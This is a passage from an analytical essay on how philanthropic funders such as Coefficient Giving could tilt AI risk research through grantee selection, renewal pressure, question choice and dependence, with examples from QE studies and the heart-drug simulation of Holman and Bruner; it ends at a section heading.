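# Grantee Selection and Pressure: How Philanthropic Funders Could Tilt AI Risk Research Without Directing It

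## Who pays for AI risk research and how money can tilt it without orders

AI risk research is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and what developers and governments could do to prevent it. Some researchers do technical work, such as testing whether an AI model deceives its users, looking for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, or working out what evidence would show that a system is safe to release. Others study laws and treaties. Others make forecasts, including estimates of the probability of a catastrophe and of "timelines", the field's word for when AI will reach a given, very high level of capability.

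AI companies employ many AI risk researchers and governments pay some, but a good part of the field outside the companies depends on grants from wealthy donors. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies robustness and deception in AI systems, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had raised over $30 million during 2025, mainly from two philanthropic foundations, a donor-backed fund, a research centre and a fund that an industry body supports. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, depends more visibly on one source. In November 2025 it received $36 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until that month. When a swarm of AI agents broke into the software hub Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the attack. Alexander Berger,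 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that infrastructure like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

These donors are cause funders, meaning they pay for research to advance a cause they believe in and do not expect to earn money from the result. A foundation that gives because it thinks AI is dangerous has a strong prior, a belief about the question that it held before seeing the new research. That prior could influence the field's conclusions even if nobody at the foundation ever asks for a particular finding.

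Tilt is a systematic difference between what a funded body of research concludes and what the same field would conclude if funding did not depend on views or topics. It can make the conclusions more alarming or less. Tilt is defined relative to neutral funding, not the truth, so it is not necessarily an error. If the funder's prior is correct, a tilted literature may be closer to the facts than an untilted one. Tilt is hard to measure because nobody can observe the untilted field.

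### How Coefficient Giving makes a grant

Most of the money Coefficient Giving moves comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's staff find and investigate grants and recommend them to Good Ventures or another funder. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages. An investigator usually identifies the potential grantee, holds a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator studies the case for one to three months, which takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. The investigator's longer write-up then goes to senior leadership for "conditional approval". Next, the outside funder does legal checks and gives formal approval. After the grant is paid, the investigator checks in with the grantee, commonly every six months, and opens a new investigation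 when an eligible grant is about to run out.

Conditional approval is the decisive step. More than 99.5% of the grants that passed it have received their money, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. The donors may still have influence, because that figure covers only the proposals that staff chose to put forward, and staff know their main donor's tastes. (Good Ventures has withdrawn from some topics.) Tuna and Moskovitz also hold two of the four seats on the board that governs the company employing the grant staff, and Tuna chairs it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. The published procedure has no stage at which staff review a grantee's findings before publication, and by default the funder does not require a written report.

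Staff have a say in what the work is about. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, Muehlhauser (2026), a grantmaker who runs a team at Coefficient Giving, listed the kinds of grant his colleagues make. They fund outside proposals, "often with some creative steering and reshaping by the investigator". They renew past grants and try to scale up the best performers. They also create new grantees by identifying a gap in the field, recruiting a founder and helping that person start an organisation. He expected a new hire to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Sums this large give the judgement of a few dozen people a great deal of influence.

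### The funders and their shares

How much influence a funder has depends on who else is paying. The best public tally is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which is regularly updated by Manifund, a grantmaking platform that is also one of the smaller funders on the list. The table gives its figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. The totals are sums of the rows.

| Funder | Where the money comes from, or what the funder is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
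|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors whom it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pool of more than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
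| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller donors | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation; Coefficient Giving is a major funder | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about 10 |
| Manifund | Donors on an open platform | 6 | 8 |
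| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Its share is falling even though its spending is more than doubling, because other funders are growing as fast or faster and the OpenAI Foundation has started from zero. According to the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and the rising prominence of AI had not yet brought in much money from newly interested donors.

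The $1 billion figure is plausible, but outsiders cannot yet confirm it. It comes from a May 2026 post in which Muehlhauser expected "in the neighborhood of $1 billion" in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, with more from other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises. Two months earlier, in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time building new organisations that could absorb large sums later. The faster pace looked likelier by September, when Smith reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes, up from a little over $1 billion in 2025. The two funds that Manifund counts list about $287 million in grants for 2026. Manifund also found large grants missing from the database, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution,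 which bring the traceable total to roughly $500 million.

The shares have other weaknesses. Manifund describes many of the numbers as best guesses, and its 2026 figure for Longview comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Some money is counted twice, as when Coefficient Giving pays BlueDot and BlueDot makes its own grants. Counting by organisation also hides the original donor. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. If those sums come on top of the $1 billion, the share that traces back to his fortune is closer to 56%.

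The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and what governments spend, so 54% is a share of philanthropic funding only. Not all of the money pays for research, since Coefficient Giving's figures include training programmes, events and other ways of drawing people into the field. Its spending on technical safety research and related work was $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before, according to Berger's letter. To know how many funders might support her work, a researcher would need a breakdown by topic, which no public tally provides.

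### Four mechanisms that need no instruction

Grantee selection is a tilt in research that arises because a funder picks people who already hold certain views or use certain methods. Suppose a foundation receives twenty proposals to study whether advanced AI systems will deceive their developers, ten from researchers who expect deception and ten from researchers who doubt it. The foundation's staff also expect deception, so they find the first group's proposals better reasoned and fund eight of them, along with two from the doubters. All ten grantees do honest work and reach the conclusions they would have reached anyway. Readers then find eight alarming papers for every two reassuring ones, in a field that was evenly split. The staff may not notice that they did anything except choose good proposals.

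Renewal pressure affects researchers after they have received a grant. It covers any change they make in what they study, write or leave out to improve their chance of the next one. For example, a scientist on a two-year grant might run three experiments, two of which reveal worrying behaviour in a model while the third finds nothing. Her renewal comes up in six months and she knows what interests the foundation, so she writes up the two striking results first and leaves the third unpublished. The foundation has told her only that it will decide again, and it may well have wanted the null result. Her guess about its preferences affects what she publishes even if the guess is wrong.

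A funder's choice of questions can make a body of research misleading even when every study in it is sound. A foundation could fund forty sound studies of ways a model might hide its goals and none on how often the standard tests for hidden goals raise a false alarm. A minister who read all forty would come away more worried than if she also knew the error rate. Yet the funder would only have chosen what to fund, as every funder must. Coefficient Giving makes this choice unusually directly when it finds a gap and recruits a founder to fill it. In his letter, Berger warned his staff about a hazard of this approach, the habit of treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who fill slots in the funder's plan. He praised the alternative of backing any project above the funder's bar, whether or not it fits a strategy.

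Single-source dependence means that a person or organisation would have no comparable income if one funder withdrew. For example, an institute of twelve people might get nine-tenths of its budget from one foundation. Its director comes to think that the foundation's strategy is mistaken and drafts an essay saying so. No one has threatened her, but twelve salaries depend on the foundation's decision, so she softens the draft or leaves it for next year. Dependence does not itself change findings, but it makes displeasing the funder riskier, which strengthens renewal pressure. It also makes selection more final, because a researcher whom the funder drops may have to leave the field. FAR.AI's announcement presents the matter as a practical one, listing the ability to withstand changes in funding among the benefits of having several supporters.

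The four can operate together, and an outsider who saw only the finished papers would have trouble telling them apart. The lopsided literature in the example of the eight believers could also have come from ten doubters who quietly changed their topic after reading the call for proposals.

### How a cause funder's interest differs from a company's

A drug company that pays for a trial of its own drug earns more if the trial goes well, so outsiders can see which result it would prefer. A cause funder has no product that depends on the answer, and it has some reason to want the truth. Coefficient Giving also pays for malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, and Berger writes that it tries to spend each additional dollar where it does the most good. If AI were much less dangerous than Coefficient Giving's staff believe, the money it spends on AI safety could do more good preventing malaria,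 so by its own principles it should want to find out.

But a cause funder does have something at stake, because it has built teams, careers and a reputation on the belief that the danger is real. Berger told Smith that the early AI bets had "aged really well", and a body of research showing the opposite would be unwelcome to the people who placed them. Sincere belief is also harder to guard against than a financial interest, since disclosure forms don't cover it. Views inside such an organisation can change, however. Berger's letter recalls that he was at first sceptical that AI work mattered as much as his colleagues thought, and says that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress better than he had. The head of the funder was admitting an error, though he was also coming round to the view that already prevailed among its AI staff.

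A philanthropic funder is harder to distinguish from a company when the donor owns part of one. Moskovitz invested in the AI developer Anthropic in 2021, in a round that raised $124 million. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the stake at an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025. By then he and Tuna had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle, which Tuna said would return any large gain to philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither they nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, although the foundation gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017. The couple can no longer get personally richer from the Anthropic shares, but the company's success still affects how much they can give, and more so as its value has risen. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put that value at $380 billion in February 2026, and WFTV's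 *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put it at $1.5 trillion when the company listed on the stock market later that year.

Coefficient Giving has since adopted a stricter rule for new investments. Manifund reports that, under a policy published on 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies but by default donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. The policy is meant to prevent the funder of AI policy work from profiting from companies that AI policy would affect. Personal ties also connect funders and AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined the company. When Smith raised the impression that Berger's organisation serves Anthropic's donors, Berger replied that it is "definitely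 not the Anthropic Foundation". Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and Smith expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for donating the new AI fortunes.

The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest hybrid of philanthropic and industry funding. It is a nonprofit whose wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs its charitable programme on what it calls AI resilience, which covers the safety of AI models. Research that led governments to restrict OpenAI's products could shrink the endowment that paid for it, so the foundation's funding might tilt research toward less alarm, or toward alarm about dangers that OpenAI's products do not pose. No one can yet test that guess against its grants, because by 1 November 2026 the foundation had not published the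 list of AI resilience grants that it said in June it was finalising. The Astralis Foundation, by contrast, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

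## Telling grantee selection from pressure

Even a complete list of the OpenAI Foundation's grants would not show whether its money had changed anyone's mind. If grantees were less worried about AI than researchers the foundation did not fund, the money might have changed their views, or people who were already less worried might have won the grants. The same problem arises with any funder, whatever its views on AI risk.

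### The two parts of a gap

The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explain the problem in *The Experimental Ideal*, a draft chapter of their econometrics textbook, with data from an American health survey. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year rated their health worse on average (2.79) than everyone else did (2.07). This is more likely because ill people go to hospital than because hospitals make people ill.

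The same reasoning applies to grants. Let Y stand for a researcher's conclusion about some question, such as the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Each researcher has two possible conclusions: Y₁ is the one she would reach with a grant and Y₀ is the one she would reach without it. Write F for the funded group, U for the unfunded group and E for an average. Then:

$$E[Y_1 \mid F] - E[Y_0 \mid U] = \big(E[Y_1 \mid F] - E[Y_0 \mid F]\big) + \big(E[Y_0 \mid F] - E[Y_0 \mid U]\big)$$

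The left side is the observable gap, the average conclusion of funded researchers minus that of unfunded ones. The first bracket on the right is the grant effect, or how far the grants shifted their recipients' conclusions. The second bracket is the selection gap, or how far the two groups would have differed if nobody had received a grant. The equation always holds because E[Y₀ | F] is subtracted once and added once. That term is the average conclusion grantees would have reached without their grants, which nobody can observe.

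The selection gap equals the difference between the groups' views before any grant only if, without grants, those views would have stayed the same or changed by the same amount. The grant effect includes more than renewal pressure. A grant buys time and computing power, and a researcher who uses them to run experiments may become more worried because of what she learns. It would be wrong to call that change a result of pressure.

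The formula is also valid only if grants don't affect unfunded researchers. This condition fails if applicants play down their doubts in the hope of a grant, or if everyone reads the grant-funded papers and becomes more worried. In both cases the unfunded group becomes more like the funded one, so the observed gap understates the tilt.

### A thousand honest researchers

Suppose a field has 1,000 honest researchers. Half of them put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% and half put it at 20%. A funder that takes the risk seriously supports 80% of the worried half and 20% of the others, which gives it 400 grantees at 20% and 100 at 2%. The grantees' average estimate is 16.4%. The unfunded group has the reverse mix, 100 at 20% and 400 at 2%, and averages 5.6%. The gap is 10.8 percentage points, although nobody has changed their mind.

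If the funder instead chooses its 500 grantees at random, both groups start at an average of about 11%. Suppose every grantee then raises her estimate by 10.8 points to please the funder. The funded average becomes 21.8% while the unfunded average stays at 11%. The gap is again 10.8 points, but pressure causes all of it. Selection and pressure can also produce this gap together. If the funder supports 65% of the worried half and 35% of the others, selection produces a gap of 5.4 points, and pressure that raises grantees' estimates by an average of 5.4 points produces the rest.

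| Cause of the gap | Funded average | Unfunded average | Gap | Average of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 16.4% | 5.6% | 10.8 | 11.0% |
| Pressure only | 21.8% | 11.0% | 10.8 | 16.4% |
| Half of each | 19.1% | 8.3% | 10.8 | 13.7% |

The last column differs because pressure changes what researchers believe or claim to believe, while selection only changes who has the money to do research. Someone who knew the field's average opinion before the funder arrived could tell the cases apart if nothing else had changed that opinion since, which is unlikely in AI.

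How much of the gap comes from selection and how much from pressure can also depend on whose reaction one measures. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) makes this point about gaps between groups in general. Suppose a grant lifts doubters from 2% to 10% but leaves worried researchers at 20%, and the funder again supports 400 worried researchers and 100 doubters. The funded average is 18%, which is 12.4 points above the unfunded average. Only the 100 doubters moved, so the grants raised the average of the 500 grantees by 1.6 points, about an eighth of the gap. Had the same grants gone to the other 500 researchers, 400 of whom are doubters, they would have raised that group's average by 6.4 points, about half of the gap. The smaller figure is the right one for judging existing papers, but the larger one matters when a funder is growing fast, as Coefficient Giving is,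 and may start to reach people it used to pass over.

### Evidence that could separate them

Grantees' finished conclusions can't show whether selection or pressure produced them, so the evidence has to come from situations in which the two would lead to different results.

| Evidence | If selection caused the gap | If pressure caused the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's views before and after a grant | No shift when the grant arrives | A shift toward the funder's view |
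| Winners compared with applicants who narrowly missed | Similar views some years later | Winners closer to the funder |
| Grants by lottery | No gap between winners and losers | A gap |
| What people say after funding ends | No change | A drift back |
| The funder changes its mind | Current grantees stay put; new grantees differ | Current grantees follow |

One way to look for pressure is to compare how risk estimates change among researchers with and without grants. A researcher might put the risk at 10% before her grant and at 18% two years later. Over the same period, colleagues without grants may have gone from 10% to 15% as AI advanced, leaving 3 points that the grant might explain. The first estimate has to come early, because someone planning to apply may already be adjusting what she says. Some AI risk researchers post dated estimates on public forums, but they are a self-selected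 group. A funder could get much better data by asking every applicant for an estimate and repeating the question during the grant. Coefficient Giving's routine check-ins with grantees may not produce comparable answers. A neutral third party would be a better collector, because applicants have a reason to adjust answers that their funder will read.

**Near misses.** Applicants just above and just below a funder's bar should be similar, so a later difference between them is mostly the effect of the grant. The comparison covers only people near the bar, and it works best when the funder scores its applications. At Coefficient Giving, the near misses would be proposals that staff dropped before conditional approval, and outsiders would need the funder's internal files to find them. Many potential grantees also never apply, since staff often approach them first. Where one funder dominates, people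 who narrowly miss a grant may leave the field and stop publishing, so the comparison group would include only those who could afford to stay.

**Lotteries.** Random choice is the cleanest design because, as Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, it makes the selection terms zero on average, so the remaining gap is the grant effect. Small lotteries are noisy, though. With twenty winners and twenty losers from the field in the example above, chance alone would often produce a gap of 2 or 3 points, enough to hide a modest amount of pressure. Coefficient Giving's ordinary grants depend on staff judgement, so they don't supply such data. A funder could create it simply by drawing lots among proposals that its staff rate as equally good. Even a lottery would miss any shading that applicants do before the draw, because winners and losers would have done it alike.

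If a funder's money shapes what researchers say, their views should change once they no longer need it. Bronars and Lott (1997), in *Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?*, used this test to find out whether donors buy votes or back politicians who already agree with them. They looked at whether politicians voted differently when they retired and no longer had donations to lose. The equivalent in AI risk research is someone who moves to a secure university post, changes fields or retires. Outsiders could begin this work now, because Coefficient Giving publishes an incomplete database of grants and former grantees go on writing in public. But a change of view after leaving may have other causes. A researcher may quit AI safety because she has stopped believing in the danger, and one who joins an AI company has a new employer to please. Cases in which a funder drops a whole topic,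 as Good Ventures has done, are more useful, since the grantees lose their money for reasons that have little to do with their own views.

If a foundation became less worried about AI risk, selection would lead it to hire and fund different people, but its existing grantees would carry on as before. Under pressure, those grantees would start to sound less worried too. But a funder and its grantees also read the same news. If both shorten their timelines in the month when a much better model comes out, that is evidence of pressure only if unfunded researchers who saw the same model moved less. A funder that changed its mind in the opposite direction from the news would provide a far better test. Alexander Berger's change of mind is a poor test because his AI staff were already convinced, so grantees who dealt with them may not have noticed a change.

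Outsiders could already begin the comparisons that rely on public statements, but these would provide only weak evidence. The stronger designs require records that funders hold or lotteries that funders would have to run.

### Why question choice escapes these tests

All five comparisons assume that funded and unfunded researchers are answering the same question. Suppose instead that a funder pays ten teams to measure how often a model deceives its user when given a strong motive, and they find that it does so in 30% of trials. Ten unfunded teams measure how often the same model deceives people in ordinary office work and find one case in a thousand. Both groups are right, and each would get the other's result if they swapped experiments. The results can differ this much without any researcher having changed their mind or held unusual views to begin with.

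Some of the tests could even be misleading when funders influence research through their choice of questions. If a lottery decided which teams received money to study deception under a strong motive, the winners would publish more alarming papers than the losers. Someone who compared the papers would conclude that the grants had changed the researchers' views, but the two groups might give the same estimate of the overall risk if asked. The only way to detect this influence is to list the questions that bear on the size of the risk and see which ones nobody is funding.

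### Central bankers and their own policy

Economists have tried to separate selection from pressure in research on quantitative easing (QE), a central bank's large-scale purchase of bonds to stimulate the economy. Economists at central banks and at universities both study how well QE works, and those at central banks are judging their employer's policy. Their situation resembles funded research on AI in one respect, which is that the institution paying for the work has already taken a position.

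Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty shades of QE*, gathered every study they could find of how quantitative easing and similar programmes affected output or prices in the United States, Britain or the euro area. They found 54 papers by 116 authors, about 60% of whom worked mainly for a central bank. The main estimates of the peak increase in output averaged 1.75% in papers with at least one central bank author and 1.00% in the others. For the price level, the averages were 1.79% and 0.54%. All the central bank papers that could be compared reported a statistically significant effect on output (one that would rarely arise by chance), but only half of the academic papers did.

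The authors then controlled for the country, the number of authors and their experience. A paper written entirely by central bankers had a peak output estimate 0.72 points higher than one written entirely by academics. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a result like that about one time in twelve, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The difference for prices was larger, at 1.28 points, and the evidence for it was stronger.

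These figures describe the gap on the left side of the formula. To see whether pressure contributed to it, Fabo and colleagues tracked the careers of 27 central bankers with usable histories. An output estimate one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) was associated with a next career move about half a step better on a six-step seniority scale, such as half the distance from Economist to Senior Economist. But they found no such link for inflation estimates, and the link with output lost its significance when they included authors who had not changed jobs within five years. They attributed that loss to out-of-date CVs and fixed review periods. Even a firm link would show only that researchers had an incentive to report large effects, which they might have ignored.

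The German Bundesbank's leaders had publicly opposed the euro area's bond purchases, so if economists follow their bosses, its researchers should find weaker effects. The Bundesbank researchers' peak output estimates were 0.88 points below those of academics, while estimates from researchers at other euro area central banks were 0.44 points above. However, only two Bundesbank papers in the sample looked at output. Selection could also explain this pattern, because economists who doubt QE may prefer to work at a bank whose leaders doubt it.

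Central bankers who feel pressure to please their employer should judge their own bank's programme more favourably than other banks' programmes. Fabo and colleagues looked for this bias in papers that covered several countries and did not find it, but there were few such papers and the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

They also surveyed heads of research at 54 central banks and received 24 usable replies. Managers at least sometimes assigned research topics in 17 of the banks and at least sometimes reviewed papers before release in 21. That control is much more direct than anything in Coefficient Giving's published procedure, so a similar gap among AI safety grantees would need a subtler explanation, such as selection or worry about renewal.

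Optimists about policy may choose central banks and sceptics may choose universities. The authors write that they have no evidence for or against this. They measured the gap and found some hints of pressure, but they could not tell how much of the gap existed before anyone took the job.

Question choice could also matter in this study, because authors decide which round of bond purchases to examine. One who hoped to report a large effect could pick a round thought to have worked well. When Fabo and colleagues compared papers on the same programme, central bankers still reported more favourable results in all 36 versions of the analysis, but the difference was significant at the 5% level in 17 versions, down from 25. Fabo and colleagues attribute the drop to having less usable data, though topic choice could also explain part of it.

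In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, Weale and Wieladek (2023) argued that a few central bank papers with very large estimates produced the gap. They reran the output and inflation comparisons with methods that give extreme values less weight. For a programme worth 1% of national income, the gap in the peak output estimate fell from 0.15 points to 0.04 under one method and to practically zero under another. In most versions they could no longer rule out that the two groups report the same effects, though this doesn't show that they do. As they disclose, they have a stake in the argument because their own papers are in the sample and they wrote one of them while working at the Bank of England.

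Fabo and colleagues replied that the extreme estimates were not mistakes. Most came from well-cited papers in respected journals, and central bankers had quoted several of them in speeches, so a method that plays them down also plays down the research that mattered most. In a new analysis, they found that the gap in output estimates was positive at every point in the distribution, from the smallest estimates to the largest, though mostly not significant. Weale and Wieladek describe the career finding as robust, while Fabo and colleagues say their critics never retested it with the new methods. The gap probably exists, mainly among the papers with the largest estimates, but 54 studies are too few to measure its size precisely, let alone how much each cause contributes to it.

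AI risk research would be harder to study in this way. Most QE papers give estimates for the same two quantities, output and prices, so their results are easy to compare. Papers on AI deception, chip controls and forecasting have no such common measure. The probability of catastrophe is a measure that AI researchers do share, but it is usually a personal judgement rather than the result of a study.

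### Why the distinction matters

The right way to correct for a gap between funded and unfunded researchers depends on its cause. The simplest correction is to subtract the gap from the funded researchers' estimates. In the example of the 1,000 researchers, this works perfectly if pressure caused the gap. The funded average is 21.8%, and subtracting 10.8 points gives 11%, the field's true average before the funder arrived.

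Under selection, the same subtraction introduces an error. It lowers the funded average from 16.4% to 5.6%, about half the true figure. It also lowers the worried grantees' estimate to 9.2%, though they honestly believe the risk is 20%, and the doubters' estimate to minus 8.8%, which is impossible for a probability. The individual estimates needed no correction. The average was too high because the funded group contained four worried researchers for every doubter, while the field had equal numbers of each. Counting each doubter four times as heavily brings the average back to 11%. Under pure pressure, where the funder chose at random, reweighting would leave the average unchanged at 21.8%.

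If a team that expects AI systems to deceive people runs a careful experiment and a model deceives its user in 12% of trials, the result is as good as it would have been from a team of sceptics. Marking it down because of who paid would discard sound evidence. Grantee selection does make it harder to judge the evidence as a whole from the number of papers or the agreement among funded experts. Pressure on grantees gives more reason to examine each paper closely, especially for results that were left out.

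Fabo and colleagues did not argue for discounting central bank research, because central banks know their own policies better than outsiders do and have a reputation to protect. They added that the academics' estimates could be the inaccurate ones, and that the gap alone could not show whose estimates were closer to the truth.

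## How choosing grantees can bias a field of honest researchers

In the example of the 1,000 researchers, grantee selection left the field's average opinion at 11% because nobody learned from anybody else. Real researchers read one another's papers, train students and advise governments, and those with more money can do more of this. Over time, a funder that only chooses people may therefore change what a whole field believes, including researchers it has never paid. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, used a case from the history of medicine and a computer simulation to show how this could happen. The funders they studied are drug companies, and several steps in their explanation work differently when the funder is trying to advance a cause.

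### The heart drugs

Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat (arrhythmia), and in the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about whether drugs that suppressed arrhythmias would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who first proposed that they might, warned in 1979 that the drugs could also make arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic about the drugs. They judged a drug by whether it suppressed arrhythmias, which served as a "surrogate endpoint" in place of survival. Such a trial took days or weeks, while a survival trial took years and cost far more.

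Drug companies looking for academic partners approached researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When the companies organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker called measuring cardiac deaths "unreasonably expensive" and another argued against Lown's system for grading patients. Researchers with other views attended but did not give talks. The companies kept funding studies of arrhythmia suppression in the early 1980s, and it gradually became the default measure, even among researchers without company money. Comparing funded and unfunded cardiologists in 1986 would therefore probably have understated how much the funding had influenced the field.

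In 1989 a randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), found that the antiarrhythmic drugs it tested did not prevent heart attacks and sharply increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner argue that grantee selection was the main cause. Morganroth defended the same method in 1986 that he had defended in 1978, before he worked with the companies, so their money had not changed his mind. The money did make him productive, and he went on to write textbooks, organise symposia and sit on government advisory panels. Several company-funded researchers later helped to lead CAST, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were corrupt.

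Winkle's career is more ambiguous. Companies funded him until he identified a potential for deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. They then cancelled his contracts. The cancellations were a form of selection because they removed a critic, but any colleague who heard about them also learned that an unwelcome finding could end their funding. Renewal pressure therefore can't be ruled out, and Holman and Bruner accept that conflicts of interest existed.

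Drug research in general offers some support for their reading. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, cite reviews which found that company-sponsored studies were more likely to favour the sponsor, although they scored at least as well as independent studies on standard quality checks. Selection would produce that pattern, but so would design choices that the checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a badly chosen dose of an old one.

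### A simulation in which money changes nobody's mind

Holman and Bruner built their simulation to find out whether selection could mislead a research community even if funding had no effect on its members' judgement. They adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In the simulation, twenty researchers choose between treatment A, which represents leaving the patient alone and succeeds in 50% of cases, and treatment B, which represents the heart drug and succeeds in 45%.

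Each researcher has a methodological bias, meaning that her way of measuring success makes a treatment look better or worse than it is. The program gives researcher *i* a personal success rate for each treatment, which it draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the true rate:

$$p_A^i \sim N(0.50, \sigma^2) \qquad p_B^i \sim N(0.45, \sigma^2)$$

The variance σ² measures how much methods differ across the community. If the standard deviation σ were 0.05, about one researcher in four would have a method that made the worse treatment look better. These researchers would be honest, but they might count suppressed arrhythmias while their colleagues counted survivors.

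The simulation then runs in rounds:

1. Each researcher tries the treatment that she thinks is better. She runs between 50 and 100 trials, a number that the program sets at random for each person.
2. She updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She uses her own results and those of the colleagues in her network.
3. The company funds everyone whose method puts the success rate of B more than 0.03 above the truth, which means above 0.48. Funding adds 20 trials a round in one version and 100 in another.
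4. With a probability of 2%, one researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives with random beliefs. The newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, and the chance of copying any particular person is proportional to that person's output.

Biologists use the same replacement step, the Moran process, to study evolution in small populations. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) applies it to a community of scientists who differ in how willing they are to take on risky projects.

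A funded researcher immediately produces more data, which moves her colleagues' beliefs, and she becomes more likely to train the next newcomer. Suppose a quarter of the researchers have funding and everyone would otherwise run 75 trials. Without the company's money, a newcomer would have a 25% chance of copying a funded researcher. An extra 20 trials per funded researcher raises that chance to about 30%, and an extra 100 raises it to about 44%. A newcomer who copies the favoured method then qualifies for funding herself, which raises the chance that the next newcomer will copy it too. The community's mix of methods therefore shifts even though no researcher changes her own method.

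Even with no company in the simulation, communities with more varied methods were less likely to settle on the better treatment, because some members were producing misleading data in good faith. Company funding lowered the chances further, especially when grants were larger, and only this additional drop counts as tilt. Holman and Bruner report that the pattern held in both sparse and dense networks.

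The effect of funding disappears if researchers all start with the same method. If σ² is zero, every researcher's method gives the drug its true success rate of 0.45, nobody reaches 0.48, and the company has no one to fund. Holman and Bruner add that the funder must be able to give selectively and the community must reward output with influence. If newcomers copied a colleague at random, funding would still buy extra data, but on average it would not spread the favoured method.

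The researchers in the simulation also accept one another's results without question. Real cardiologists could have asked whether suppressing arrhythmias was a good measure, and some did. Researchers who argue about methods before pooling results would be harder to mislead, so the simulation shows that selection can bias honest people but not how often it does.

### Why a second funder can make things worse

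In Holman and Bruner's model, adding an independent funder made the research community less reliable. The funder, modelled on the US National Science Foundation, supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. Half of the researchers without company money meet that standard. A company grant of 20 trials lifts everyone who starts above 55 past it, so nine in ten company-funded researchers qualify. The independent funder therefore mostly amplifies the company's choices, even though it has no preference for the drug. In the real case, too, many of the company-funded cardiologists received public grants.

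They propose instead that the independent funder ignore trials the company paid for. Half of each group then qualifies, and the community becomes significantly more likely to choose the better treatment. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that a real agency would struggle to find out who had paid for what. Research on technology companies supports their objection. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, counted more than a thousand people listed on Meta's research blog as recipients of its funding or fellowships, but found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company's money. The comparison is rough, since some recipients write many papers and others none.

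The policy would be easier to apply in AI safety, because Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants. The problem the policy addresses could also arise there. FAR.AI points out that having several supporters makes an organisation's budget safer, but if smaller funders judge applicants by work that Coefficient Giving paid for, the extra supporters don't make the field as a whole more balanced.

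### A company that has to find its friends

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto thought the original simulation made selection too easy, because the company knew every researcher's bias from the start, which no real funder could. They built a version in which the funder has to learn whom to back.

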